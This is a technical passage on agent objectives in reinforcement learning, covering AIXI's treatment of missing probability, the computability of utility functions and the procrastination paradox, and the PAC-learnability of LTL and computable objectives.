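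With discounted reward, a finite history is scored by the reward the agent received before the history ended. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that this is equivalent to the agent entering a state where the reward is always 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death at least as good as any other outcome, so an agent that knows its environment switches from avoiding certain death to seeking it. With ordinary probabilities, the same subtraction would not change which policy is best.

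Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 as it keeps surviving, even if the true chance does not. Because AIXI can never observe its own death, the evidence it collects always favours safe environments over dangerous ones.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. A program that gets stuck may be a bad predictor, and its failure to produce more output is no reason to expect the world to end. They propose to treat the missing probability as ignorance. The semimeasure then represents the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In effect, each of these distributes the missing probability in some way among the possible continuations.

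To get a single value from the set, they use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expectation to probabilities that do not add up. For a utility u ≥ 0 and a semimeasure ν, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν guarantees to scores of at least b. For the semimeasures in question, this equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives. An agent that maximises it is planning for the worst case. In practice, wherever a prediction breaks off, the agent assumes the lowest-scoring continuation.

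Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment can show how the readings differ. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the action's number. But each time the agent takes action 2, the environment stops with probability 1/2 before giving the reward. The reward at step t has a discount weight of 2⁻ᵗ.

An agent that always takes action 1 never risks anything, and its value is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its t-th reward with probability 2⁻ᵗ. On the death reading its value is

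2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3,

so action 1 is better.

On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst possible rewards after a prediction stops. Rewards can only be 1 or 2, so it assumes a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Always taking action 2 therefore guarantees the same total of 1 as always taking action 1, plus an extra 1 at each step the environment reaches. The extra rewards add 1/3, so action 2 is now better, with a value of 4/3.

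If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would give no reward, and the value of always taking action 2 would be 2/3 on both readings. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the readings always agree for discounted reward when no reward is negative and 0 is possible. The ignorance reading can thus rank policies differently because of a reward that the environment never gives. But adding a constant to every reward cannot reverse this reading's ranking, since the worst case shifts by the same amount as everything else.

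Neither reading is clearly right. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death reading. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. They mention a third option, Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the predictions at each step so they add up to 1.

### What each reading does to computability

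The ignorance reading has one technical advantage. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, under this reading, the optimal value is computable from below if the utility is continuous, nonnegative and computable from below, and the beliefs are also computable from below. The worst-case rule gives each unfinished history the lowest score it could end up with. When a program raises its estimate of a continuation's probability, its estimate of the optimal value can therefore only stay the same or rise.

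This can fail under the death reading. Suppose ending now scores 0 and continuing scores −1. A program that has not yet found any probability of continuing estimates the value at 0, and must lower the estimate as it finds more. If rewards can be positive or negative, the estimate may move in both directions, so the value of discounted reward is only limit-computable.

A value computable from below does not improve Leike and Hutter's result, because their ε-optimal version of AIXI needs only a limit-computable value. Updating on a history also means dividing by its probability, and the value may then no longer be computable from below. Wyeth and Hutter point out that an agent could avoid updating by choosing a whole policy in advance, since a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later, except after histories of probability 0.

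### Why the infinite tail is excluded

Wyeth and Hutter restrict their agents to preferences about events at finite times. They exclude tail events (those that no finite number of steps can affect, such as returning to base infinitely often) because such events often have no optimal policy.

Their example is a version of the earlier button problem, but it does not involve a tail event, because acting determines the score immediately.

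A small change supplies the missing case. Suppose the robot can press the button only once. If it presses at step t, the environment returns it to base infinitely often with probability 1 − 1/t, and otherwise never. If it never presses, it never visits base. By waiting longer to press, the robot can bring the probability of visiting base infinitely often arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy makes it equal to 1. A finite MDP cannot produce this example because its transition probabilities cannot depend on an unlimited count of steps. A short program can keep such a count, so AIXI has to consider such environments.

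## The dispute over whether a utility function must be computable

Continuous objectives are easier to work with, but that doesn't make other objectives irrational. Decision theorists, who call an objective a utility function, disagree about whether a rational agent's utility function has to be computable. Much of the argument is about one example, in which an agent has to press a button at some point but doesn't care when.

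### The procrastination paradox

The example comes from work on agents that can rewrite their own code. Yudkowsky (2013) named it in *The Procrastination Paradox*, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014) described it in detail in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. At each step the agent can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it doesn't press now, then at the next step it will either press or have a good argument that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button will be pressed, so it doesn't need to press now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses.

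Fallenstein and Soares formalise this with an agent that presses by default and does something else only if it finds a proof, in some formal theory T, that the alternative is at least as good. To justify waiting, the agent must rely on the proofs its later self will find, so T has to prove statements of the form "if T proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove such a statement only if it already proves φ. If T proves these statements for every φ, it therefore proves everything, including that waiting is harmless.

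If standard set theory is consistent, it can't prove that all its theorems are true. An agent that reasons in this theory finds no justification for waiting and presses the button. But the agent also can't justify replacing itself with a new version that reasons in the same theory, even when the change is obviously safe.

Using a different theory at each step does not necessarily help. Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if an infinite chain of theories extends ordinary arithmetic and each theory proves the next one sound, the theories can be true only of nonstandard number systems. These systems contain numbers larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Such a theory can consistently imply that the agent presses at some step, even if the agent never presses at an ordinary-numbered step.

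Fallenstein and Soares describe a partial solution that depends on the form of the goal. There is an infinite chain of sound theories in which each theory proves the next one right about a restricted class of statements. These say that something checkable holds at every step, as "the robot never touches water" does. "The agent presses at some step" is not of this form, but a comparison of discounted rewards is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, action a is at least as good as action b if and only if, for every T and T′,

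(a's discounted reward up to step T) + (the most that later steps could add) ≥ (b's discounted reward up to step T′).

The left side is an upper bound on a's value and the right side is a lower bound on b's. Any computable objective allows a comparison like this in a known computable environment, because a program can calculate both bounds as closely as needed.

The paradox can arise without proofs. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent asks a reflective oracle how likely it is that a later agent will press, and must press if the answer is below 1. The only consistent answer is 1, so no agent is obliged to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if none does. The post relays Fallenstein's suggestion to require a continuous utility function, so that sufficiently late actions hardly matter. The discussion below the post raises a doubt about this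 requirement. Someone may think that, however large t is, a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies is not almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely, and that preference is discontinuous.

### Demski's argument

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses the button to argue about computability. The agent now gets 10 if it ever presses and −10 if it never does. Demski's target is a view called reductive utility, which has three parts:

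- A possible world is a complete physical description of the universe.
- A rational agent's preferences come from a utility function that gives each world a number.
- A program can compute that function to any precision.

Demski has not seen anyone write down the whole view, but expects that many people assume much of it. The usual reason given for the third part is that an agent has to be able to compute its utility function in order to use it.

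The third part fails for the button because the button's utility function is "reach the goal" on a different scale. A history can be written as a string with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and 0s elsewhere. After a program has read any finite number of 0s, the score could still be 10 or −10, so no program can score the history 0000… to within 1.

One could try to avoid the problem by describing worlds differently, for example by adding a first digit that is 1 if the agent ever presses. A program could then read the score off that digit. Demski objects that this encoding allows a string, 1 followed by endless 0s, that describes no possible world. The agent also cannot observe the digit while it is still deciding whether to press.

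Since the preference itself seems coherent, Demski proposes to start from events instead of worlds. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory of this kind in the 1960s. An event is any proposition the agent can consider, such as "I press today", and each event E has a probability P(E) and a desirability V(E). These must fit together so that, for any other event A,

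V(E) · P(E) = V(E and A) · P(E and A) + V(E and not A) · P(E and not A).

V(E) plays the role of expected utility given E. In the orthodox theory, the agent calculates it from the utilities of worlds, but here the agent can assign it directly, and there may be no fully specified worlds.

In Demski's example, the agent initially assigns probability 2^(−(t+1)) to pressing the button at step t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and probability 1/2 to never pressing it. After n steps without a press, its probability of ever pressing the button is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), so its expected utility is 20/(2ⁿ + 1) − 10.

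| Steps without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

These values satisfy the rule. At the start, the agent has a 1/4 chance of pressing at step 1, worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of not pressing, worth −10/3, so the expected value is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. Pressing now is always worth 10, so the agent presses immediately.

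This answers the argument that an agent must be able to compute its utility function to use it. The agent needs only expectations, which it can compute exactly here. But that is no reason to give up utility functions on worlds. Ordinary probability theory produces the same table, and Demski acknowledges that one could also begin with events in ordinary probability theory. A planner in a finite MDP does something similar when it computes the probability of reaching a goal without being able to score each trajectory.

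Demski later called the contrast between the two views a false dichotomy, set up to make three points: beliefs can be about events directly, utilities can be too, and an uncomputable function on worlds seems less strange if the agent works only with coherent expectations of it.

### When the expectation is uncomputable too

In a review posted below the essay, Vanessa Kosoy asks how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the relevant expectations are computable. Kosoy gives an example in which the expectation is uncomputable too. A device picks a random program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, runs it, and presses the button at step n if and only if the program halts after n steps.

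The process is computable. The device reads at most n bits in n steps, so a program can find the probability of any n-step prefix by checking at most 2ⁿ cases. But the probability that the device ever presses is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω. The expected utility is therefore 20Ω − 10.

A program that computed Ω would solve the halting problem. Each halting program of k bits contributes 2⁻ᵏ to Ω, so one can run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions as they halt. Once the total is less than 2⁻ᵏ below Ω, any program of at most k bits that is still running will run forever, because halting would push the total above Ω.

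Observing any number of steps without a press doesn't make the probability of a later press computable. Let Ωₙ be the probability of a press in the first n steps, which a program can compute. After n steps without a press, the probability of a later one is (Ω − Ωₙ)/(1 − Ωₙ). Anyone who could compute this could also compute Ω.

Kosoy's example shows that when a utility function is not computable, its expected value may not be computable either. The example requires an environment that can run arbitrary programs, which no finite MDP can do. But an agent that considers every computable environment, as AIXI does, has to consider the one in Kosoy's example.

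Demski would drop countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a press at some step equals the infinite sum of the probabilities of a press at each step. No agent can enforce that rule by checking finitely many beliefs. Without it, the agent may give "the device presses at some step" any probability c between Ω and 1, and no finite set of its beliefs will conflict.

This makes the expectation computable but distorts the agent's beliefs. Since Ω is not computable, every computable choice of c exceeds it. After n steps without a press, the agent's probability of a later one is (c − Ωₙ)/(1 − Ωₙ), which falls towards (c − Ω)/(1 − Ω) rather than 0. If c = 1, the agent remains certain that a press will come, however long it has waited. The excess probability, c − Ω, is assigned to a press that happens at no ordinary step, much like the press in a nonstandard number system. An agent with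 these beliefs could procrastinate just as the original one did.

Demski prefers logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as computation proceeds. It rules out beliefs that someone could too easily exploit with bets. The agent estimates utility as it would any other uncertain quantity, and it needs no utility function defined on worlds. In the simple button problem, such an agent presses if it has any doubt that it will press later.

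But if waiting has some benefit, Demski concedes that the agent might wait forever, because logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about uncomputable questions. Demski tentatively suggests letting people correct the agent, so that a system counts as misaligned if a person watching it would object that it should press the button now. That might stop an agent from waiting too long, but it doesn't give the agent a reliable estimate of whether it will ever press. Kosoy remained unconvinced that logical induction solves the problem.

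### Settling for limits

Other readers of the essay suggested a weaker requirement. For example, someone about to see the code of a running program might gain 2 units of utility if the program ever halts. This preference seems sensible, but no program can compute the utility from the code. One commenter proposed allowing utilities that a program can approximate over time. Another thought the reasoning implied that limit-computability is enough, but doubted whether such utilities are legitimate.

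An advantage of limit-computability is that averaging preserves it. If a bounded utility function is limit-computable, and the policy and environment are computable, then the policy's value is also limit-computable. A program can clip the n-th approximation to the utility to the known bounds, then average it over all prefixes of some sufficient length. As n grows, these averages converge to the policy's value. This holds even with Kosoy's device, where the value is 20Ω − 10.

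Under the weaker requirement, the agent gets no error bound, so it can't tell how much it might lose by acting on its current estimate. The requirement also excludes familiar preferences such as "keep returning to base" and the long-run average, which both need two nested limits, so it is still too strict if the aim is to allow every preference that seems coherent.

### Whether discontinuous preferences are worth having

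Kosoy considers discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated, and would rather understand the computable case thoroughly before generalising. Kosoy also points out that a discontinuous utility function may have no optimal policy. The button that gives more utility the later it is pressed is an example, but Demski's button has an obvious optimal policy, which is to press it immediately.

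When no optimal policy exists, Demski would aim for bounded loss, but has not worked out how to do so. A bounded utility function still has ε-optimal policies, but the agent may not be able to find one because it may not be able to compute the values it has to compare.

Demski's main motive is to avoid ruling out preferences that people may actually have. The civilisation example supports this, because wanting humanity to survive indefinitely is neither obscure nor obviously confused. A commenter added, rightly it seems, that a computable utility function may be easier to maximise, but that this is no evidence that it captures what someone wants. Kosoy's objections give good reasons to study computable utilities first and to expect trouble with uncomputable ones, but they don't show that uncomputable ones are irrational.

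Another commenter argued that people rarely evaluate their whole utility function. Someone running a company can weigh the immediate costs and benefits of a decision without estimating the company's total profit. Demski replied that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo also rely on shortcuts, but they learn them from feedback, which at some point requires a true score. They can get one from a finished game of Go, but not from an endless history in which nobody has yet pressed the button.

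### Which preferences give a computable utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences between gambles, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Lopez-Wild (2025), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, asks when that function is computable. The theorem covers infinite sets of outcomes, including trajectories, and assumes four things:

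- **Order.** The agent can rank any two gambles, allowing ties, and the ranking is transitive.
- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not reverse their ranking.
- **No infinite differences.** If Q ranks strictly between P and R, some mixture of P and R is no better than Q and another is no worse.
- **Computable continuity.** If one gamble is strictly better than another, so is every gamble close enough to it, and likewise for "worse". For any simple gamble, a program can also list regions that together contain exactly the better gambles, and do the same for the worse ones.

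A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes from a fixed countable list, each with a rational probability. For histories of the button, the list can be all infinite strings that are 0 from some point on.

Under these assumptions, the agent maximises the expected value of a computable utility function. The function is unique up to multiplication by a positive computable number and addition of a computable constant. The construction assigns the values 0 and 1 to two simple gambles, R and a better one, S. A gamble that ranks between them has the value q if the agent is indifferent between it and a mixture that gives S with probability q and R otherwise. A program can confirm strict preferences, though it can't always recognise indifference, so it narrows down q by finding mixtures slightly worse and slightly better than the gamble.

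Demski's button satisfies the first three assumptions, because its preferences come from expected utility, but it fails the fourth. Consider a gamble with equal chances of pressing on day one and never pressing, which is worth 0. Never pressing is worse than this gamble, while a first press on any day t is better, because it is worth 10. As t grows, a first press on day t gets closer to never pressing, since the two histories agree for longer. So there are options better than the gamble arbitrarily close to one that is worse. Decision theorists often call the third assumption "continuity" too, but it concerns small changes in probability and does not limit the importance of distant events.

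Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If the outcomes form a computably compact space, a computable utility function produces preferences that satisfy all four assumptions. The trajectories of a finite MDP form such a space, so for them the four assumptions hold exactly when the agent has a computable utility function. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse holds more generally.

Gambles matter here because they give the program a scale on which to measure how much better one outcome is than another. Gerard Debreu's theorem obtains a utility function from a continuous ranking of outcomes alone, but *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) showed that this can fail when everything has to be computable.

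Lopez-Wild argues that humans, animals and algorithms are most likely computable agents, and infers that their utility functions are computable. The button example shows that this doesn't follow. An agent with Demski's preferences can rank any two simple gambles exactly, because each listed outcome has a finite description that shows whether it includes a press. If the total probability of a press is p, the gamble is worth 20p − 10. The agent has difficulty ranking only gambles that it knows as processes, such as Kosoy's device, where no finite list shows how likely a press is.

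## Learning in an unknown environment (2021–2023)

A learner is given the states, the actions and the objective, but unlike a planner it has to estimate the transition probabilities by acting. For some objectives, no finite amount of experience makes those estimates accurate enough to guarantee a nearly optimal policy.

### What counts as learnable

Learning has two phases. In the first, the agent collects N samples, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. At each step it either acts from its current state or resets the environment to the initial state. In the second, it outputs a policy and is evaluated only on that policy's value, no matter how badly it did while exploring. Yang allows resets because a general objective scores whole trajectories from the initial state, so the agent must be able to return there and try again.

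Samples are random and can mislead, so no learner can promise a good policy every time. The usual standard is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and adapts an idea from Leslie Valiant's work of 1984 on learning from examples. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, an objective is PAC-learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function C such that, for every ε > 0, every δ between 0 and 1 and every MDP with states S and actions A, the algorithm

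- takes at most C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|) samples, and
- outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ.

C may depend on the objective but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them and so couldn't use them to work out when to stop. A reusable objective, which scores sequences of features, is PAC-learnable if it is learnable under every labelling function.

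The printed definition has "for all environments" before "there exists an algorithm". Read literally, this would allow a different algorithm for each environment, including one with the best policy already written into it, so every objective would be learnable. The theorems need one algorithm that works in every environment, and *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* words its own definition that way.

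The standard has two versions. The first counts only samples, and the learner can consult an oracle that returns the exact score of any infinite trajectory. In the second, C limits the number of computing steps, so the learner has to be an ordinary program that computes the scores it needs.

Neither version requires efficiency. Many authors also require C to be a polynomial, as the 2021 paper does for samples, but Yang and colleagues drop this requirement to separate objectives that can be learned only inefficiently from those that cannot be learned at all.

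### Two worlds that look the same

The 2021 paper's negative result rests on two very small environments. In both, a robot starts in a room with a red button and a blue button. In the first environment, each press of the red button takes the robot to the goal with probability p, and each press of the blue button takes it to a trap with probability p. Otherwise a press does nothing. In the second environment, the buttons' effects are swapped. The robot can switch between buttons freely while it is in the room, but it can never leave the goal or the trap.

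The objective is to reach the goal. Always pressing the correct button achieves this with probability 1, however small p is, while always pressing the wrong button achieves it with probability 0.

Suppose p is one in a million and the agent takes 10,000 samples. The probability that no press has any effect is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 0.99. In that case, the agent's observations are the same in both worlds, so it can only guess which choice is worth 1 and which is worth 0.

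Mixing the buttons doesn't help, because the robot eventually leaves the room under any policy, and the press that takes it to the goal in one world would take it to the trap in the other. The policy's values in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so no policy is ε-optimal in both if ε is less than 1/2.

This gives a lower bound on N. The probability of seeing nothing in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. When that happens, the agent outputs the same policy in both worlds, or chooses among policies with the same probabilities, so in at least one world it fails at least half the time. A failure rate of at most δ in both worlds therefore requires (1 − p)^N / 2 ≤ δ, which for δ below 1/2 means

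N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3 million samples when p = 10⁻⁶ and 2.3 billion when p = 10⁻⁹. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, and the agent doesn't know p, so no choice of N is guaranteed to be large enough.

An agent that kept sampling forever would almost certainly see a press take effect eventually, and would then know which button to use. But it has no stopping rule, because after any number of presses with no effect, p could still be smaller than it had assumed.

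With discounting the same mistake is cheap. Suppose the robot scores γⁿ for first reaching the goal at step n, with γ = 0.99. The value of always pressing the correct button is

pγ / (1 − γ + γp),

which is about 0.0001 for p = 10⁻⁶. The wrong button is worth 0, so choosing it costs only 0.0001.

The agent can now decide in advance how many presses to try, because the number depends on ε, δ and γ, all of which it knows. For ε = 0.01, the choice of button matters only if p is above roughly 0.0001. At that probability, about 45,000 presses are enough to see at least one take effect 99% of the time. If none does, either the agent was unlucky or p is so small that any policy is good enough.

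The number of presses needed grows as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99999, the setting that Bozkurt and colleagues used for steps without progress, the same guarantee takes about 46 million presses. At this γ and p = 10⁻⁶, choosing the wrong button lowers the discounted score by 0.09. The learner therefore needs more samples as the discounted score gets closer to the objective "reach the goal".

### Which temporal goals are learnable

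*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* proves that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the goal is met. "Reach the flag within 15 steps" is learnable, but "reach the flag", "never touch water" and "keep returning to base" are not. Finitary goals are also the only LTL goals that a program can score, so an LTL goal is learnable exactly when it is computable.

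The proof extends the two-worlds argument from "reach the goal" to every other non-finitary formula by using a trajectory on which the formula never becomes settled. The trajectory starts with a finite stretch and then repeats a loop forever. It satisfies the formula, but after any number of repetitions, switching to the same fixed continuation would violate it. The paper calls such a trajectory uncommittable. For "never touch water", the loop can be staying on a dry tile and the continuation a step into the water. For "keep returning to base", the loop passes through base and the continuation never returns there.

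The next step is to label the two worlds to match. The states in the room have the labels of the loop. Those labels continue beyond the goal, while the states beyond the trap have the labels of the bad continuation. A trajectory then satisfies the formula exactly when the robot reaches the goal. Anyone who could learn the formula in these two worlds could also learn "reach the goal" in them, so the same lower bound applies.

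Some formulas, such as "reach the flag", need the reverse, where the loop violates the formula and the continuation satisfies it. The trap then continues the loop, and the goal leads to the satisfying continuation. Every non-finitary formula has at least one of these two kinds of trajectory. The proof is to translate the formula into a finite automaton and find an accepting cycle from which the automaton can still reach a rejecting one, or vice versa.

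The result also covers learners that can sample any state and action without having to travel there. Even if such a learner spends all N samples in the room with the buttons, it still has a (1 − p)^N chance of seeing nothing. The paper's definition of learnability requires polynomially many samples, but the negative half does not rely on that requirement, because the lower bound rules out any bound on the number of samples that does not depend on p.

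In 2021, Rajeev Alur and colleagues independently proved a related result, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety goals. As Yang points out, their proof shows that at least one safety goal is not learnable, whereas the LTL theorem determines whether each individual formula is learnable. Researchers had also known since at least 2002 that average reward has no PAC guarantee without further assumptions. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the two worlds show why.

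The paper's algorithm for finitary goals translates the formula into a progress-tracking automaton, combines it with the environment, and gives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. This leaves an ordinary problem of maximising total reward over a fixed number of steps, for which learning algorithms with PAC guarantees already exist. The automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, but is often much smaller. For "reach the flag within 15 steps" it needs only 17 states: one for each step on which the robot is still looking, one for success and one for running out of time.

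The theorem concerns guarantees, and an algorithm without one can still work well. Yang notes that many algorithms learn good policies on standard benchmarks such as balancing a pole on a cart, even though the goal there, "always up", is not PAC-learnable. The benchmark has one fixed set of physical laws, while the theorem's guarantee must hold under every possible set.

### Experiments with existing algorithms

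The 2021 paper also tests whether published algorithms for LTL goals need more samples when the important transitions are rarer. The authors ran 15 algorithms, combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards (including Bozkurt and colleagues') with three standard learning methods. They adjusted the learning rates and some other settings so that every algorithm could converge within 100,000 steps.

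One test used the two-worlds environment with the goal "eventually reach h", where h is the good state. It combined five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 with 21 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000. Training was repeated for each combination until the standard error of the success rate was at most 0.01. A run succeeded if the learned policy was within 0.1 of optimal.

With Q-learning on Bozkurt and colleagues' rewards, the success rate rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grows, and a smaller p moves the curve towards larger sample sizes. The paper says the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grows exponentially as p falls, but that wording needs some care. The five values of p were spaced by a constant factor, so growth in proportion to 1/p would also multiply the number of samples by a constant factor at each step. The theoretical minimum for a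 90% success rate in both worlds grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001.

The second test used a grid in which some tiles trap the robot forever and the others are sticky, meaning that a move can fail. The experimenters varied the probability of failure from 0.6 to 0.9. They allowed up to 90,000 samples, or up to 150,000 for algorithms that had not converged by then. The other algorithms and the second environment gave similar results.

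The proof establishes that no algorithm avoids the problem, which a test of 15 algorithms could not do. The experiments show that the effect is already visible at p = 0.001, well within the range of events that matter in practice. Someone who runs one of these algorithms in a new environment cannot tell which of the curves applies.

### Every computable objective is learnable

The 2021 paper left open whether agents can learn the discounted versions of LTL, and conjectured that they can learn at least those that approach LTL in a limit. Yang and colleagues answered the question in 2023 with two general theorems:

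- Every continuous objective is PAC-learnable when only samples count.
- Every computable objective is PAC-learnable by a program.

In practice, a designer only has to examine the objective, not environments, policies or learning algorithms. Yang and colleagues used the second theorem to give the first proofs that reward machines, geometric LTL and Bozkurt and colleagues' discounted LTL are learnable.

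The proof turns any continuous objective into a problem that existing algorithms can solve:

1. Find a horizon H such that trajectories that agree for H steps have scores within ε/3 of each other.
2. Choose any state s and action a. Score each prefix of length H as if the pair (s, a) followed it for ever. The environment may make this continuation impossible, but that does no harm, because the objective is defined on all sequences.
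3. Treat each history of up to H steps as a state of a new MDP. Give no reward before step H, and then give the score from step 2.
4. Run a learning algorithm for total reward over H steps, and ask for an (ε/3)-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ.

The new MDP is the tree of histories described earlier for planning. Its states must be histories because the learner in step 4 requires rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Yang and colleagues use ORLC as the learner, an algorithm that Christoph Dann and colleagues published in 2019.

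The total error has three parts. The best policy's true value may be ε/3 above its value under the replaced scores, the learned policy's true value may be ε/3 below its value under those scores, and the learner may add another ε/3 of error. The published proof counts only two of these errors and uses ε/2 in steps 1 and 4, so its argument guarantees only a policy within 3ε/2 of optimal. Changing ε/2 to ε/3 repairs the proof.

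When only samples count, the oracle supplies the scores in step 2. A program has to compute both the horizon and the scores. If the objective is computable, the program can find a horizon H by the search described earlier and use the objective's approximation in place of the exact score, since that approximation depends only on the first H steps.

The two theorems differ on the discounted reward that counts step i only if Turing machine i halts. This reward is continuous, so a learner with an oracle needs only finitely many samples. The second theorem doesn't apply, because even an agent that knew the environment perfectly would have to find out which machines halt.

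### Learnable does not mean affordable

Treating histories as states makes the state space impractically large. Discounted reward with γ = 0.9 and a precision of 0.01 needs a horizon of 66 steps. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs, so it has 40⁶⁶, or about 5 × 10¹⁰⁵, histories of that length.

ORLC's guarantee makes the number of samples even larger. Ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors, the 2021 paper gives its bound as

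(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ).

In the new MDP, |S| is the number of histories. With ε = 0.05, the second term alone is more than 10²²⁰.

Most of those samples are unnecessary. The new MDP has an astronomical number of states, but its transition probabilities depend only on the last state and action of each history, so the agent still has only 40 lists of probabilities to estimate. Suppose it can sample any state and action at will, and scores lie between 0 and 1. If the errors in each estimated list add up to at most η, then planning with the estimates loses at most Hη. To keep the loss within 0.05 over H = 66 steps, η can be about 0.00076. By a standard bound on sample frequencies, about 47 million samples of each state-action pair are enough to estimate all 40 lists this accurately with probability 0.95. The total of about two billion samples is a lot for a robot but feasible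 in a simulator.

An agent that has to travel to each state needs a more careful method, because some states may be hard to reach. But a state it can hardly ever reach within 66 steps has little effect on any policy's value.

The heavy computation is harder to avoid. If an objective gives 1 to a single secret sequence of 66 actions and 0 to all others, an agent that can only submit sequences and see their scores has 4⁶⁶, or about 5 × 10³⁹, sequences to try, even if it knows the environment perfectly. Objectives with a known structure are much easier. A reward machine with three internal states turns the 10 states into 30, which an ordinary learning algorithm can handle. The general algorithm proves that learning is possible, but it is impractical for problems of realistic size.

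Some objectives also require many samples, whatever the algorithm. Suppose a robot that first reaches the goal at step n scores 1/log₂(n + 2), and one that never reaches it scores 0. The objective is continuous because the score falls to 0 as n grows, but the score falls extremely slowly. The horizon is 1,022 steps for a precision of 0.1 and about 10³⁰ steps for 0.01.

A better algorithm would not avoid this, as the two worlds show. If p = 2⁻⁵⁰, the correct button is worth about 0.02. To guarantee a policy within 0.005 of optimal with probability 0.95, the agent has to tell the worlds apart, which takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ samples. For a precision of 0.0025, the same argument with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gives about 3 × 10³⁰ samples. The objective is PAC-learnable under the 2023 definition, but it would fail the older requirement of polynomially many samples.

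### Learnable objectives that are not computable

The conditions in the two theorems are sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues show this with an objective on sequences of two features, a and b. It gives 0 to the single sequence

abaabaaabaaaab…,

in which the runs of a's grow by one each time, and 1 to every other sequence. The objective is discontinuous at that sequence, since after any prefix of it a different continuation scores 1. It is therefore not computable either.

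Yang and colleagues argue that every policy scores 1 in every environment, because a finite Markov chain has probability 0 of producing this sequence. That is true of policies with finite memory, but their definition lets a policy use the whole history. In an environment where the agent can choose a or b at each step, a policy that counts could produce the sequence and score 0. The objective is still learnable without any samples, because a learner can output any policy that depends only on the current state, and such a policy scores 1 with probability 1.

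In the second counterexample, mentioned earlier, Yang adds a noncomputable constant to a computable objective. The constant shifts every policy's value equally, so any algorithm that learns the original objective also learns the sum.

Both examples are learnable because a learner only has to compare policies, which doesn't require the score of every trajectory or the exact value of any policy. In the first example, the learner can easily avoid the troublesome trajectory, and in the second, the uncomputable part cancels out of every comparison. Nobody would want to use either objective. Yang and colleagues know of no published objective that resembles the first, and they conjecture that most, if not all, of the learnable objectives in the literature are computable. The 2021 theorem rules out similar examples among LTL goals by showing that the noncomputable ones are not learnable.

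### Guarantees for agents that know more

The negative result applies to a single algorithm that must succeed in every finite environment. With some prior knowledge of the environment, an algorithm can do better, and several researchers had used such knowledge before the theorem appeared. Yang describes two examples from 2014.

Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues assume that the learner knows a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities. In the two worlds, a limit of 0.001 makes a finite number of samples enough. For δ = 0.05, the learner must be allowed at least 2,302 samples, and a simple strategy succeeds with that number. The learner keeps pressing one button until something happens, and guesses at random if nothing has happened after 2,302 presses.

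In larger environments, knowing the limit lets the agent work out which transitions are possible, because it can rule out any that it fails to see in enough attempts. A planner needs this information for goals such as "keep returning to base". The limit also restricts how long success can take, but not by much. In a corridor of 10 states where each step forward succeeds with probability 0.001 and otherwise sends the agent back to the start, reaching the end takes about 10²⁷ steps on average. A guarantee that covers every environment consistent with the limit has to allow for times this long.

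Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu instead assume a known time within which the environment settles into its long-run behaviour, and their guarantee depends on that time. This assumption is more direct, since slow convergence makes the two worlds hard, but in a new environment the time is usually unknown too.

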